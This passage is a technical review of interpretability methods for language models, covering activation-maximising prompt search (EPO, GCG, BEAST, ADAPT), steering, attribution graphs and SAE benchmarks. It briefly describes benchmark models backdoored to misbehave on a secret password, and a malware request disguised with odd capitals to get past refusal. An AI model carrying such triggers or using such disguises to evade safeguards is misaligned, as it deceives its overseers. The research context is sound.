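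At a cross-entropy of about 4, the generated prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the top passages from the Pile. But the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Activations below about 5 had many unrelated causes, so someone who ran the search once and got a prompt with an activation of 2.4 could have misunderstood what the neuron does, and the prompt would have given no sign that the search had failed. Comparing the result with the top passages from a corpus is a safeguard, because a search that finds only lower activations than those passages produce has not finished.

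A successful search does not always lead to an explanation. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO found prompts that produced a higher activation than any text in the corpus, where the maximum was 4.6. But the best prompts included numbered list items, the word "depending", and words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem". Thompson and colleagues could not tell what, if anything, these had in common.

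They also tested EPO on 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared the results with a scan of 100 million tokens. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO's prompts aligned with the directions more closely than any passage from the scan. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. So for these directions, EPO's advantage came from text unlike anything in the corpus. Random directions may not represent anything meaningful in the model, so the result may not apply to neurons or SAE latents.

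### SAE latents and ContextBench

Thompson and colleagues left applying EPO to SAE latents for later work. Cardoso and colleagues report that a first attempt in 2024 went well and produced moderately interpretable prompts. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with *ContextBench*, a benchmark that includes 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the latents by hand to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they are active on single tokens or across whole passages. They left out very common and very rare latents and favoured interesting ones, so the set is not a random sample.

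For each latent, they searched for text that maximized the latent's highest activation on any token, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes text that repeats the same word, because such text is easy to predict. The upper limit is loose enough that the "UCLA" prompt in the table above would pass, assuming its cross-entropy is about the same under Gemma as under Pythia.

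On about 95% of the 102 Gemma latents, EPO's best text activated the latent more than Neuronpedia's best example passage did. It also beat GPT-4o's texts on 97%, although GPT-4o had seen each latent's label and top passages before writing them. These win rates are more trustworthy than the study's average activations. Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the highest one among the corpus examples, so no corpus example should score above 1, yet one scored 35. Such an error in the divisor would distort the averages but wouldn't change which text won on a given latent.

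In some cases, the searches corrected an existing explanation. Neuronpedia's description of one latent was misleading, because the latent responds mostly to the number "1". Texts that GPT-4o wrote from the description hardly activated the latent, while EPO and its variants found texts that did activate it. For another latent, the top passages suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but texts about famous people of the past activated it more. A corpus with few passages about those people could easily have led to the narrower label.

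Graham and colleagues also developed two variants of EPO that can change many tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, every 50 steps, GPT-4o receives the current prompts with their activations and writes new prompts, including grammatical paraphrases of the best ones. EPO then continues from the result. GPT-4o does not see the latent's label, so it has to infer the pattern from the prompts.

EPO-Inpainting uses a different kind of language model, LLaDA, which fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. Every 15 steps, the method freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the latent is most active, along with a random selection of the others, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. This keeps the tokens that seem to matter and makes the text around them more natural. The method could fail when one token makes the latent active on another, because LLaDA may rewrite the first token if the latent isn't very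 active there.

Both variants did somewhat better than plain EPO. EPO-Assist reached a higher activation on 57% of the latents and a lower one on 38%. For EPO-Inpainting, the figures were 60% and 37%. The gains were largest for latents that respond to many different words. The extra models add little computation because EPO rarely calls them.

The benchmark also includes models trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret password. When the search targeted that behaviour instead of a known unit, EPO recovered one-token passwords in 5.1% of cases and never recovered longer ones.

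### Beam search and ADAPT

A search can also work without gradients. BEAST, which also comes from work on attacking chatbots, builds a prompt from left to right by beam search, which develops many partial prompts in parallel. Cardoso and colleagues' version keeps 128 partial prompts, extends each in 32 ways by adding a token to which the model assigns a high probability, and keeps the 128 results with the highest activation. After ten rounds, the prompts are ten tokens long.

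BEAST needs no backward passes, and its prompts tend to be plausible because the model suggests every token. But it can't change earlier tokens. Cardoso and colleagues also measured a latent's activation only on the last token, so if a latent responds to a single word, the search has to add that word again in every round to keep the activation high. The final prompt repeats the word several times, even though a better choice of earlier words might have activated the latent more.

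Their own method, ADAPT, combines beam search with swaps:

1. It runs three separate beam searches, which can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as add them at the end.
2. It takes the best prompts from any stage of these searches, up to ten in total, and improves them over 25 rounds.
3. In each round, it makes either swaps from the gradient's shortlist or swaps to tokens that the model considers likely at that position, with equal probability.
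4. It reserves two places for prompts from each beam search, so that close copies of one prompt cannot take over. The other places go to the prompts that improved most.
5. It gradually increases a penalty on high cross-entropy, so fluency counts little at first and more towards the end.

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with the three older methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the latents by the same three properties that Graham and colleagues used and sampled from every group. The table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column.

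| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

A method wins on a latent even if its activation is only slightly higher, so these figures do not measure the size of the difference. ADAPT's average activation, relative to the best corpus example, was also at least as high as every other method's in each layer. Among the older methods, GCG did best in early layers and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining them worked.

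A run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so searching for all 16,384 latents in one of these dictionaries would take about 15 days. ADAPT is therefore better suited to studying a few latents than to labelling a whole SAE.

ADAPT can also look for text that activates two latents at once, which even a large corpus may not contain. The simplest target would be the sum of the activations a and b, but a search could maximise it by raising only one of them. Cardoso and colleagues instead used

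(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120 on this measure, while 9 and 1 score about 3,260, although both pairs sum to 10. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the films' character Tony Stark. The search could not combine some pairs of latents, for instance when each responds to a different word but both have to be active on the same token.

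### What limits the search

ADAPT's design follows from experiments on why GCG fails. Among the tokens the gradient ranked highest, a token's rank was a poor guide to whether it would raise the activation. But when Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient estimates accounted for more of the improvements. The gradient is therefore useful for ruling out most of the vocabulary, but much less so for choosing among the tokens that remain.

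The gradient shortlist also leaves out some good tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues tried swaps to which the model assigned high probability, many of the successful ones had poor gradient estimates. The tokens with the worst estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting. GCG would never try them because they do not make the shortlist. This is a good reason to mix both kinds of swap, as ADAPT does, rather than only measuring more candidates from the same shortlist.

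GCG's results also depend on the starting prompt. Cardoso and colleagues tested two starting prompts from their main comparison. The one that had led to the highest activations on average was written by a language model, and the one that had led to the lowest was a string of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each prompt on 50 latents, most of them difficult, and the model-written start gave the higher maximum in 62% of cases. Because they chose the two prompts based on their earlier results, the experiment shows that some starts are better than others, but it is weaker evidence that model-written starts are better in general.

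Even runs from the same prompt gave different results. The typical gap between the best and worst of three runs was 20% of the highest activation in the corpus. A good starting prompt helps, but repeated runs are still needed, as the 60 runs on the "example" neuron also suggest.

### Why studies disagree about EPO and GCG

Graham and colleagues found that EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92.4% of latents, but Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. Both comparisons used latents from the same model, but they measured different things and divided the computation differently.

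Graham and colleagues counted only texts within their fluency range, and most of GCG's texts fell outside it. For about a fifth of the latents, GCG produced no valid text. They also ran GCG as EPO with a population of one prompt, while EPO had eight. If each prompt produced the same number of variants, EPO measured eight times as many candidates at every step. This may be why EPO's average activation was higher even without the fluency filter (3.33 compared with 2.18), although the problem with the divisor makes these averages uncertain.

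Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG and EPO only on the highest activation each reached, ignoring fluency. They gave each method six prompts and 50 steps. GCG ran an independent search from each prompt, and only the best result counted. EPO gave its prompts different fluency weights, from 0.1 to 15, so most of its computation went into prompts that could not reach the highest activation. Its prompts also tended to become small variations of one another, because any one of them could take over several of the six places.

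The two studies' results are compatible. If fluency doesn't matter, several independent GCG searches are a better way to reach a high activation than one EPO population using the same amount of computation. EPO is more likely to find a strongly activating text that is also fluent, but Graham and colleagues' figures probably overstate its advantage because they gave GCG less computation. Neither study compared the two methods with equal computation and the same limit on fluency.

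### Do fluent prompts explain a unit better?

Thompson and colleagues designed EPO to favour fluent text because they expect fluency to help people interpret a unit. Graham and colleagues add that fluent texts are more likely to occur in practice and to show patterns that hold for other inputs. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency matters much for interpretation. They argue that a rule favouring fluent text is necessary when an attack has to get past a filter for strange inputs, but that a person interpreting a latent has no such filter to get past.

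They first tested whether a fluency penalty helps the search itself by keeping it from getting stuck in gibberish. They ran GCG on the 50 difficult latents with penalties of four strengths. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty hindered the search. ADAPT avoids most of this drop in activation by introducing its penalty late.

They then had the same three raters, one of them an author of the study, compare prompts for 60 latents from three searches: GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT. A rating of 1 meant the prompt showed no recognisable pattern, and a 5 meant the pattern was obvious and matched the corpus examples. The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. Among the GCG prompts, ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). The great majority of those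 that activated the latent more than the best corpus example were interpretable, even without a fluency penalty.

These results show that gibberish can be informative. An ungrammatical prompt about magnets can still contain the word "magnetism". But the raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top examples from the corpus, along with the tokens most likely to follow each prompt, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted a pattern they already knew. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets will notice "magnetism" among ten unrelated tokens. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell which of the ten matters. Fluency might be most useful to readers who don't know the pattern, and the study did not test whether a prompt alone reveals it.

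The correlation between activation and clarity could also arise because some latents respond to one distinctive word, which a search may find easily and a rater may recognise easily. The two would then rise together across latents, even if raising the activation of a given latent did not make its prompt clearer. ADAPT's better ratings are not evidence against encouraging fluency either, since ADAPT penalises text that isn't fluent and half of its swaps use tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

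A fairer test would give people only the generated prompts, some fluent and some not, and ask them to predict the latent's activation on new text. Borowski and colleagues ran a test of this kind with generated images.

Part of the disagreement is about what cross-entropy measures. In Graham and colleagues' study, five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy. The sentences ranged from GPT-4o's natural prose to EPO's much rougher text, so the differences were easy to see. Graham and colleagues also note that generic or repetitive text tends to have low cross-entropy.

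Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO on directions that represent traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They obtained one such direction by subtracting a model's average activations on examples without the trait from those on examples with it. They then searched for eight-token prompts that pointed the model's activations away from that direction. The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent.

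Starting the search from a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly", instead of random tokens, gave more fluent prompts with little loss of effect. This may produce readable text with less loss of effect than a strong penalty would, but the researcher has to guess in advance what the direction represents. For an unexplained latent, a poor guess could keep the search close to the wrong idea.

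## Whether knowing what activates a unit explains what the model does

Suppose a search always found the text that activates a unit most, and a reader always drew the right rule from it. The reader could then predict the unit's activation on new text, but might still not know how the unit affects the model's answer.

### Same activating text, opposite effects

In a simple MLP layer, each neuron has a list of input weights w and a separate list of output weights v. If x is the list of numbers the neuron receives, it computes

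a = ReLU(w · x)

and adds a × v to the residual stream. Most SAEs likewise use one direction to compute a latent's activation and another to write it back. A label based on activating text describes only w.

Take two invented neurons, A and B, with the same input weights, which both have an activation of 2 at the end of "Happy new". For each unit of activation, A raises the score for "year" by 1, while B lowers it by 1. Suppose that without them the model would be equally likely to write "year" or "home". With A alone, the probability of "year" is

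e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

With B alone, it is 0.12. The two neurons have the same top passages and heat maps, and every search would find the same prompts for both, so only an experiment on the output can distinguish them.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". This effect is hard to guess, because the latent's output direction is close to the directions the model uses to score "primary" as the next token, which suggests that amplifying it would make the model write "primary" itself. The latent seems to record the current word, which later layers then use to predict the next one.

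By contrast, a latent in layer 22 promoted forms of "hair", but none of these were among the tokens that activated it most. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues measured an input score and an output score for 100 random latents in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The input score is the share of a latent's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent after the words "In my experience," raises the probability of the best-ranked of those 20 tokens. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, output scores were high and input scores were near zero. In the layers between, both were low. Few latents scored high on both.

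### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how much the source of a label matters by comparing three kinds of label for about 12,000 neurons and SAE latents. GPT-4o mini usually wrote the labels.

Public databases such as Neuronpedia supplied most of the labels based on activating text.

For labels from vocabulary projection, they calculated which tokens the unit's direction promotes and suppresses most, without running any text through the model. If v is the direction and U is the table that turns the model's final activations into token scores, the projected scores are

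s = U × LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before scoring tokens. GPT-4o mini then described what the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens had in common.

The amplification method ran 32 random passages through the model twice, once normally and once with the unit held at a high activation. GPT-4o mini then labelled the unit by describing the tokens whose scores changed most. Unlike projection, amplification accounts for what later layers do with the unit's output. Both methods need over a hundred times less computation than scanning even a small corpus.

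Each label then faced two tests. In the input test, another language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the unit's average peak activation was higher on the first five. The steering test checked the label against the unit's effect:

1. The researchers gave the model three short openings, such as "I think", and let it write up to 25 tokens after each while they changed the unit's activation.
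2. They repeated this at four strengths, two positive and two negative, chosen to change the model's predictions by fixed amounts. This gave 12 texts.
3. They made two more sets of 12 texts in the same way, using two random other units.
4. GPT-4o mini read the label and all three sets, and picked the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test for two groups of SAE latents. The uncertainty is two to three percentage points.

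| Source of the label | Llama-3.1 8B, MLP layers: input test | Steering test | GPT-2 small, residual stream: input test | Steering test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Amplification | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| All three, one label written from the combined data | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| All three, separate labels joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

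Scores on the input test can be far below 50% because a tie counts as a failure, and a latent may tie by being at zero on all ten sentences. Labels from activating text did much better on this test than the other labels. On the steering test, the other labels show little or none of their expected advantage in this table. The advantage was clearer for latents in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, where projection scored 56.5% and activating text 49.2%. For the MLP latents of GPT-2 small, every kind of label scored between 34% and 41%, not far above guessing.

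Labels based on a unit's effects therefore don't always describe those effects better. Even the best labels often failed the steering test, though the test itself may be partly responsible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy, and a unit that affects the output only in certain contexts may do little after the prompt "I think".

Combining the sources usually helped because they often supply different information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the labels of 100 latents for which both the activating-text label and the projection label passed the tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the projection label was more general than the activating-text label, and in the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. The sample excluded latents with a failed label, so the share of mismatches among all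 latents could be higher.

A long label made from all the data gives a model more material for writing sentences, and a single activating token in one of them may be enough to pass the input test. Some of the gain from combining may therefore come from covering more possibilities rather than from a better understanding of the unit.

Effect-based labels can also help find activating text that a corpus scan missed. In some SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, up to 29% of latents looked "dead" because no text in Neuronpedia's sample activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 such latents. A language model wrote 150 of the prompts from the latent's effect-based labels, and the rest were random combinations of the tokens behind the labels. Of the latents in the residual stream, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% of those in MLP layers. One latent whose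 projected tokens concerned games and players activated on a sentence about "player agency" and "branching narratives".

A single token after the marker that opens a text was enough to activate 73% of the revived latents, while the written sentences activated only 12%. The experiment shows that many of these latents were not dead, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report how many would have activated on 1,600 prompts made from unrelated tokens. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the labels helped.

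### Tracing a chain of units

Ablation and steering measure a unit's total effect on the output. Removing the image network's units for snow, mountains, houses and trees showed that the network needed them to recognise ski resorts, but didn't show which later units used them. Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps between a unit and the output.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. While an SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it replaces a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

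To explain one answer to one prompt, they build an attribution graph:

1. They run the prompt through the model and replace its MLP layers with the transcoder's units.
2. They add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the real MLP outputs. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position copies from the others, at their values in the original model. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
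3. They calculate how much each active unit adds to the input of each later unit and to the scores of the output tokens. These amounts are the graph's edges.
4. They remove the parts that contribute little to the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They label the remaining units by hand and group those that play a similar role.

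Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges easy to calculate. If a source unit has activation a and its connection to a target unit has weight w, the edge is

A = a × w

Suppose a unit for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a unit that promotes "Austin". The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If other units contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the "Austin" unit's total input is 3, and it becomes active when its threshold is below 3.

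The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer in a different way from the original. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing units in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

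Activating examples were essential for making the graph readable. Before labelling, it is a network of numbered units. By reading passages on which the units were active, Lindsey and colleagues could identify groups for Dallas, Texas and capitals, as well as groups that promote the name of a capital or the word "Austin". The edges then suggested these steps:

1. The units for Dallas activate the units for Texas.
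2. The units for "capital" activate the units that promote the name of some capital.
3. Both groups activate the units that promote "Austin".

The graph also contained a more direct route, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The examples could not show whether the Texas units contributed to the answer. Those units might activate whenever "Dallas" appears without affecting what the model says next. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting each group of units to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas units also reduced the activity of the Texas units but left the units that promote a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the units that promote a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

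The researchers then suppressed the Texas units and activated units for California, which they had found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". Memorised knowledge about Dallas would not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. They had also fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

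### When activating examples suggest the wrong mechanism

Researchers can check labels more strictly on addition, because they can test every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through Claude 3.5 Haiku and plotted each unit's activation on all of them. For 36 + 59, the graph showed parallel paths. In one, a unit for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activated units for sums ending in 5. Others used the approximate sizes of the numbers to reach a sum near 92, and together the paths gave 95.

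The intermediate unit for 6 and 9 is necessary because of how units add up their inputs. Suppose a unit receives p(x) from the first number and q(y) from the second, so its input is h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y). Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the unit is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is above twice its threshold. At least one term on the right must be above the threshold too, so the unit is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no unit can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model first needs units for particular pairs of digits, whose outputs a later layer can combine.

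Ameisen and colleagues report that they made many mistakes when they labelled these units from ordinary passages alone. They mislabelled the unit for 6 + 9 as a unit for sums ending in 5, because the number that followed in the passages ended in 5. Both labels fit the passages but describe different steps of the calculation. A unit for sums ending in 5 should also be active for 7 + 8, while a unit for 6 + 9 should not. Most concepts have no complete table of cases like the one for addition, so similar mistakes may be common and much harder to notice.

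Suppressing units supported the explanation overall, but not in every detail. When the researchers suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the units for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even in these cases, the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

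The error terms account for part of the remainder. They affect later units but have no explanation, and they can make up most of a graph. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and scrambled words, the model refused, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so nobody could trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

The graphs also treat attention as fixed. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the model writes "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a unit that responds to text following "(B)" and was active on "1945". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention layers.

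A graph also covers just one prompt and shows only the units active on it. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no unit was active on all twelve. A unit that seems to mean "write 'during'" may therefore have that role only in some contexts. Inactive units can matter too. The model has units that promote declining to answer, and units for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about a familiar person, a researcher has to know that the units for declining would otherwise have been active.

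The replacement model matches the original well over short distances. The influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier unit. One layer after a change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. The case studies are also a lenient test, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of units and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest.

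The results may not carry over to other models either. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates units for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", at the line break before it writes the second line of a couplet. Changing these units at the line break changed the rhyme, while changing them at other positions had no effect. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Ma and Rui later replaced the activations at the line break in other models, and this had a clear effect in only one of them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software that builds these graphs for popular models with public weights, so other researchers can check such findings in those models.

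### Do SAE latents beat simpler methods?

If SAE latents are the parts a model computes with, they should help detect concepts in its activations and control what it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with simpler methods on both tasks. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels, so each had a matching latent.

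For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained it. These were compared with texts that did not, which in the evaluation included near misses that used a related word in a different sense. The simplest alternative to the SAE is to take the model's average activations on texts with the concept and subtract its average activations on texts without it. Saini and colleagues also used this method to find directions for traits such as sycophancy. The activation of the resulting direction on a new text measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the model's activations steers the output.

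In the steering tests, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a total of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. The table shows averages over the layers. Detection scores are AUROCs, where random guessing gives 0.5.

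| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

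The latents did poorly on both tasks. Even a classifier that only counted words detected the concepts far better than the latents with matching labels. But most of the gap in detection came from how the latents were chosen. Choosing them with labelled texts, rather than by their labels, raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that Neuronpedia's labels are partly responsible, because they often name particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

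The table also supports the distinction between what activates a unit and what the unit does. The linear classifier found directions that detected concepts almost perfectly but steered the model worse than the latents did. Choosing latents that were better detectors did not improve steering.

Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong latents for steering, since many of them have little direct effect on the output. After removing latents with low output scores, they reached 0.546 in one layer of the larger model and 0.470 in another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. These scores are close to LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580 but far below prompting's, which are about 1.07 in both layers.

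The filter accounts for only part of the improvement in these figures. Arad and colleagues' own set-up scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it, so filtering improved the results by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because when the filter removes a latent, that latent's concept is left out of the average, while LoRA's average still covers all the concepts.

In the strongest reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For every latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens that activate the latent predicts the tag. Their score combines precision and recall but penalizes false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counts about ten times as much as one missed post. They also required a minimum output score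 and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

With these labels, steering on several forums matched the LoRA result that Wu and colleagues had reported, though prompting remained better. When Jørgensen and Hansen measured only whether the concept appeared in the answer, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed. Removing the requirement on output scores made little difference, so latents whose activations closely matched a topic tended to promote it even when the researchers had not selected them for their effects. They call this surprising, since a correlation with a topic does not guarantee an effect on the output.

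This is good evidence that what activates some latents matches their effect on the model's output. It is weaker evidence about a typical latent, because the 50 pairs are the best matches from an SAE with about 131,000 latents. The tags may also be easier targets than Neuronpedia's labels, since prompting scored higher with them too. The LoRA result comes from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to the model that is more useful for research than in products.

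Another defence is that the benchmark leaves out the main advantage of SAEs, which is that they can suggest concepts nobody was looking for. A difference of averages needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. SAEs also seemed to be the best available method for two tasks named in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). One is interpreting preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them, and the other is preventing unwanted behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite an example of the second, in which SAEs stopped a model from writing regular expressions in code with the least harm to its other abilities.

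The results therefore count against using an SAE latent to detect or promote a known concept when a prompt or a few labelled examples would work. They don't show whether SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts.

### Units that respond to both pictures and words

Some units respond to the same subject in pictures and in writing, so researchers can apply the same tests to both. In 2021, OpenAI researchers described neurons of this kind in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One responded to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and to pictures of the word "spider". The model also classified an apple as an iPod after the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

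These neurons are in the part of CLIP that processes images, so written words reach them as pixels. Covering part of the picture or changing the pixels along a gradient therefore works for the word as it does for the spider. The neurons show that an image network can connect a word with its subject, but the problem of searching over tokens remains.

SAE latents in models that accept both text and images allow a closer comparison between the two kinds of input. In 2024, Anthropic researchers described a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. Amplifying the latent made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can therefore use top examples and steering on the same latent for both kinds of input. To search for new inputs that activate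 it, they would still have to adjust photographs in small steps and swap tokens in text.

A latent may activate on both the bridge's name and a picture of it without playing the same role in both cases. It might help the model continue a sentence about the bridge but contribute nothing when the model describes a photograph, where other units could supply the same information. Ablating the latent in each case would test this.

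Steering can also produce labels for visual latents. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses models that combine an image network with a language model. It gives such a model an empty image, adds one latent's direction to the image network's activations, and asks the model what it sees. The answer is a label based on the latent's effect, and producing it requires no images that activate the latent. Larger language models gave better labels. Showing the model the images that most activate the latent while also steering it improved the labels on all four measures, much as combining inputs and effects had helped with latents in language models. However, the language model is interpreting an unusual signal, so the label may include the language model's own associations.
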